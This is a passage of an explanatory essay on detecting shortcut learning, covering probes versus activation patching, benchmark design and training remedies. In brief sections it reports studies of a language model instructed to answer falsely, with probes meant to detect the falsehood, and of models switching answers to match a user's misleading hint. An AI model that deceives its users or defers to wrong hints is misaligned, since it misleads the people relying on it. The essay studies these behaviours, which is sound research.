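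The separate effects of parts of a real network may also not sum to their combined effect. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained image networks on pictures with a visible digit in the corner that almost always matched the class. For a ResNet18, this raised the error rate on clean pictures from 4.3% to 25.3%. They then divided the network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on the pictures with matching digits and the others on clean ones. Exposing one block at a time to the matching digits caused very few extra errors, totaling about 11% of the full increase across the six blocks. Protecting one block at a time prevented far more errors, totaling about 144% of the increase. Depending on which experiment they ran, researchers would have concluded that each block hardly mattered or that several mattered a great deal.

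### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe can read the force from an orbit network, or the right answer from a language model that gives a wrong one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons for caution about such findings. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the quantity, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A very flexible probe can succeed by fitting noise. Even if the information is present, later layers may never use it.

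Researchers test whether a model uses the information by changing its internal activity. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, record one component's activity during the first run, and insert it into the second. If the output moves towards the answer for the first input, the component affects the answer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two methods on a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid without error. The network keeps a list of numbers for each patch of the picture and produces its answer from one more list for the whole picture. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the patches with shapes more than 90% of the time, but changing those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, yet inserting one from a picture with two shapes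 could change the answer for another picture from 1 to 2. The task is artificial, and the result for the last layers is partly due to the network's design, since information left in the patches at that point has little or no way to reach the answer. Still, the probe worked best where the information no longer affected the answer.

The same question arises for probes meant to detect falsehoods. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether simple statements were true. They split its activity into 16,384 features and ranked them by their weight in a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, although chance would give between 2 and 3. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13%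 of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still always answered "true" or "false", so a general breakdown did not cause the changes. The probe had found some of what the model used, but the size of a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the answers.

Patching can also locate a shortcut. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied multiple-choice questions with four kinds of misleading hint, such as a remark by the user that the answer is B when it isn't. They looked for the attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) responsible for the hints' effect. In three language models, resetting eight heads to their activity without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of the answers that the hints had changed. Resetting eight random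 heads reversed at most 8%. In a larger model, the effect was spread over more heads. The heads also played only a modest role when models answered in their own words.

The study also shows how a control can go wrong. The last stage of training had made two models respond more strongly to hints. Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after that stage, which moved each version 61 to 73% of the way towards the other's behaviour. But for one model, some of the random sets of six layers used as a control had as large an effect, because they included a layer with another important head. The researchers then drew 20 new sets for each model that avoided such layers, and none moved the behaviour by as much as 30%.

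When experimenters plant a shortcut themselves, they can also try to reproduce its effect. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained a small language model on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only in negative reviews. Putting that name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 63.5%. They then used a neutral name instead, but set the suspected components to the activity that the actor's name had produced in them. Accuracy was 72.1%, so those components carried a little over half of the effect.

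An intervention can put a network into an internal state that it wouldn't reach naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's natural states for one class fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first number from (r, 0) with the second from (0, r), both on the circle's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the circle. They found such departures from natural states with three common intervention methods. The departures are harmless if the later layers don't respond to the difference. But an unnatural state can also activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and these may produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Resetting random heads controls for the size of the disturbance but can't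 exclude this possibility.

### From the forward check to the parameter shift

The forward check avoids these problems because it examines only the answer, but a simple example shows its weakness. Suppose a sensor records y = ax + n, where x is a lamp's brightness, a is the exposure time, and n is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The lamps' brightness is also normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. A model has to work out x from y.

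With an exposure of 0.1, a lamp of brightness 9 gives a reading of about 0.9. A model that ignores the reading and always answers 6 would predict a reading of 0.6. The difference is much smaller than the noise, so the answer passes the forward check. With an exposure of 2, the same answer predicts a reading of 12 when the actual reading is about 18, so it fails. The check is therefore weakest when the data are least informative, which is also when a model can rely most on its prior. Passing the check also means little if a model was built to pass it, as Boltz-1x was built to avoid overlapping atoms.

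A parameter shift is more demanding. Give the model the same reading of 10 twice, once with an exposure of 1 and once with an exposure of 2. Simple division gives 10 and 5. The best estimate also takes the prior into account and, with the numbers above, is

x̂ = (ay + 1.5) / (a² + 0.25),

which gives 9.2 for the shorter exposure and about 5.1 for the longer one. A model that always answers 6 doesn't move at all. Neither does one that has learned to read brightness from y alone. A model that has merely noticed that longer exposures go with darker lamps might move from 9.2 to 8, which is the right direction but the wrong amount. Exposures outside the training range make the test stricter, since the model can't have learned those answers by interpolation.

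Pfungst applied the same logic to the correlate when he kept still until the fourteenth tap and Hans stopped at 14. Among the later cases, adding methyl groups to glucose came closest to a parameter shift, because simulation had predicted how binding should weaken with each added group. But the prediction was an approximation, so a mismatch could come from an error in the simulation.

The model must also be able to detect that the parameter has changed. If every training example had the same exposure and the input doesn't include it, a wrong answer at a new exposure is not evidence of a shortcut. And the routes being compared must make different predictions, as fitting an ellipse and calculating forces do after a sudden change of speed.

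### Correlates that nobody has thought of

All of these tests depend on someone knowing the mechanism or suspecting a correlate. For correlates that nobody suspects, the usual safeguard is to test on a new hospital, camera or family of proteins and hope that the correlate is different there, but it may not be. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns to recognise cows by the pasture around them. Photographs from another country would probably show cows on grass too, so testing on them would probably not reveal the problem.

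*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* shows mathematically that held-out data are a reliable test when the correlate reverses or becomes much weaker there. Many popular benchmarks seem not to meet this condition. If models relied on a correlate that failed in the held-out data, the models with the best scores on familiar data should often do worse than other models on the held-out data, but they usually do better. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* found this pattern in most of the leading datasets it examined and concludes that they probably don't test for harmful correlates. It recommends looking for events that changed many circumstances at once, such as a pandemic.

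Average accuracy can also hide a correlate that fails on part of the held-out data. Suppose the correlate holds for 70% of a held-out group and reverses for the other 30%. A model that relies on it heavily scores 95% on the first part and 60% on the second, while a model that relies on it less scores 85% and 80%. The first model has the higher average, 84.5% compared with 83.5%. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the held-out data on which models with better accuracy on familiar data did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the held-out data. A search like this can find some subsets by chance, so a good check is whether the pattern also holds for models that were not used in the search.

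Researchers collect prospective data after fixing the model, so the model can't have memorised the data and its developers can't have tuned it on them. The unpublished Mac1 structures provided this protection. But new cases from the same source usually have the same correlates. Next year's X-rays from one hospital will have the same markers as this year's, and a newly published protein structure may be a near-copy of an old one.

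Software can search for correlates too, but its findings need checking. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods and tests 12 of them on artificial data. Three gave a false alarm every time there was no shortcut, and four never detected a shortcut, however strong it was. Requiring at least 7 of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but this rule would miss the weakest planted shortcut, which only 5 methods detected. The user also has to name the attribute to look for, such as sex or age, so the software can't find a correlate that nobody has thought of. Many of the methods detect only that the attribute is readable, not that the model uses it.

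### Whether a stable correlate is a fault

Some researchers would readily use a correlate that has held in every hospital and every year tested. They think a model should be judged mainly by how well it performs where people will use it, and that how it reaches its answers matters less. The best evidence for this position comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). On 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains, Nastl and Hardt compared models that used only features with a causal influence on the target with models that used all available features. The models with all the features were more accurate on every task, both in the original domain and in new ones, and their accuracy didn't fall more sharply in new domains.

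*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the result is unsurprising if many non-causal features were stable across the domains. It adds that the relation between several causal features and the target changed, and that Nastl and Hardt didn't check for this before choosing those features. The experiment would then show that the assumptions behind causal prediction did not hold in these data, but not that the approach fails when those assumptions hold. This is a fair point about the theory, but it gives limited help to model builders, who can't assume that the causal features are stable either.

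The case for judging a system by its mechanism is strongest where nobody can test the system. A record of stability only covers the conditions in which people have collected data. People who understand why the data and target are linked also have some idea of when the link will break. For example, chest drains may go with a pneumothorax in one new hospital after another and still be absent in untreated patients. Judging the system by use would also reveal this fault, but only if the test set contained enough untreated patients, and someone has to understand why patients have drains to know that those patients should be included. No such test set exists for the questions on which a reporter matters most.

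A mechanism is no guarantee either. Newton's law gives a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury, and experimenters may draw the mechanism too narrowly, as may have happened with glaucoma and the optic disc. Refusing a useful correlate also has a cost. In the two-cue example, if there is a probability p that the correlate becomes useless after deployment, the expected accuracy of following it, in per cent, is

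95(1 − p) + 50p = 95 − 45p,

which is below the mechanism cue's 90% when p is greater than 1/9. Both sides could accept this calculation. They differ over how well past tests can estimate p, and for a model that will work in familiar conditions under regular checks, the estimate may be quite good. For conditions unlike any in the data it is mostly a guess, and so is the assumption that a failure would cost no more than an ordinary mistake.

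### Training a model to look in the right place

When a model wrongly relies on a correlate, an obvious remedy is to train it to look elsewhere, as with the penalty on heat outside the lungs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether such training changes what a network relies on or only how its heat maps look. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and made one feature correlate with the type of clothing: a coloured square in the corner, the kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. At the strongest setting, the correlate matched the clothing in 95% of the training pictures.

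Two of Dembinsky and colleagues' methods rewarded heat maps that concentrated on the clothing. They raised the share of heat on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the correlate was random at test time. Another method added training pictures that showed only the clothing, on a plain background, without rewarding particular heat maps. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved the heat maps less. The researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy with the correlate randomised, so all these gains may be slightly too high.

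They also measured reliance directly, by subtracting a network's accuracy on the correlate alone from its accuracy on the clothing alone. Training on clothing-only pictures shifted this difference towards the clothing most clearly when the correlate was a square or a strongly correlated background. Some of the shift may come from familiarity, since these networks had trained on the kind of picture used in the test. But familiarity can't explain their better accuracy on complete pictures with a random correlate. The method worked less well against the tint, which remains on the clothing after the background is removed.

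In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the training pictures in the opposite way. They found the regions whose removal pushed a network towards a wrong class, blurred or filled them in, and trained the network to give the right answer anyway. For a version of CLIP, they report accuracy gains of 5.7% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 18.0% on artistic renditions. Their method doesn't distinguish correlates from real features. A network that recognises swans only by the neck has learned something true about swans, but it fails when the neck is out of view. The accuracy gains suggest that the network can now recognise objects in more than one way. To find out which parts of a swan picture it uses, researchers would have to cover the head, neck, wings and background separately and in combination.
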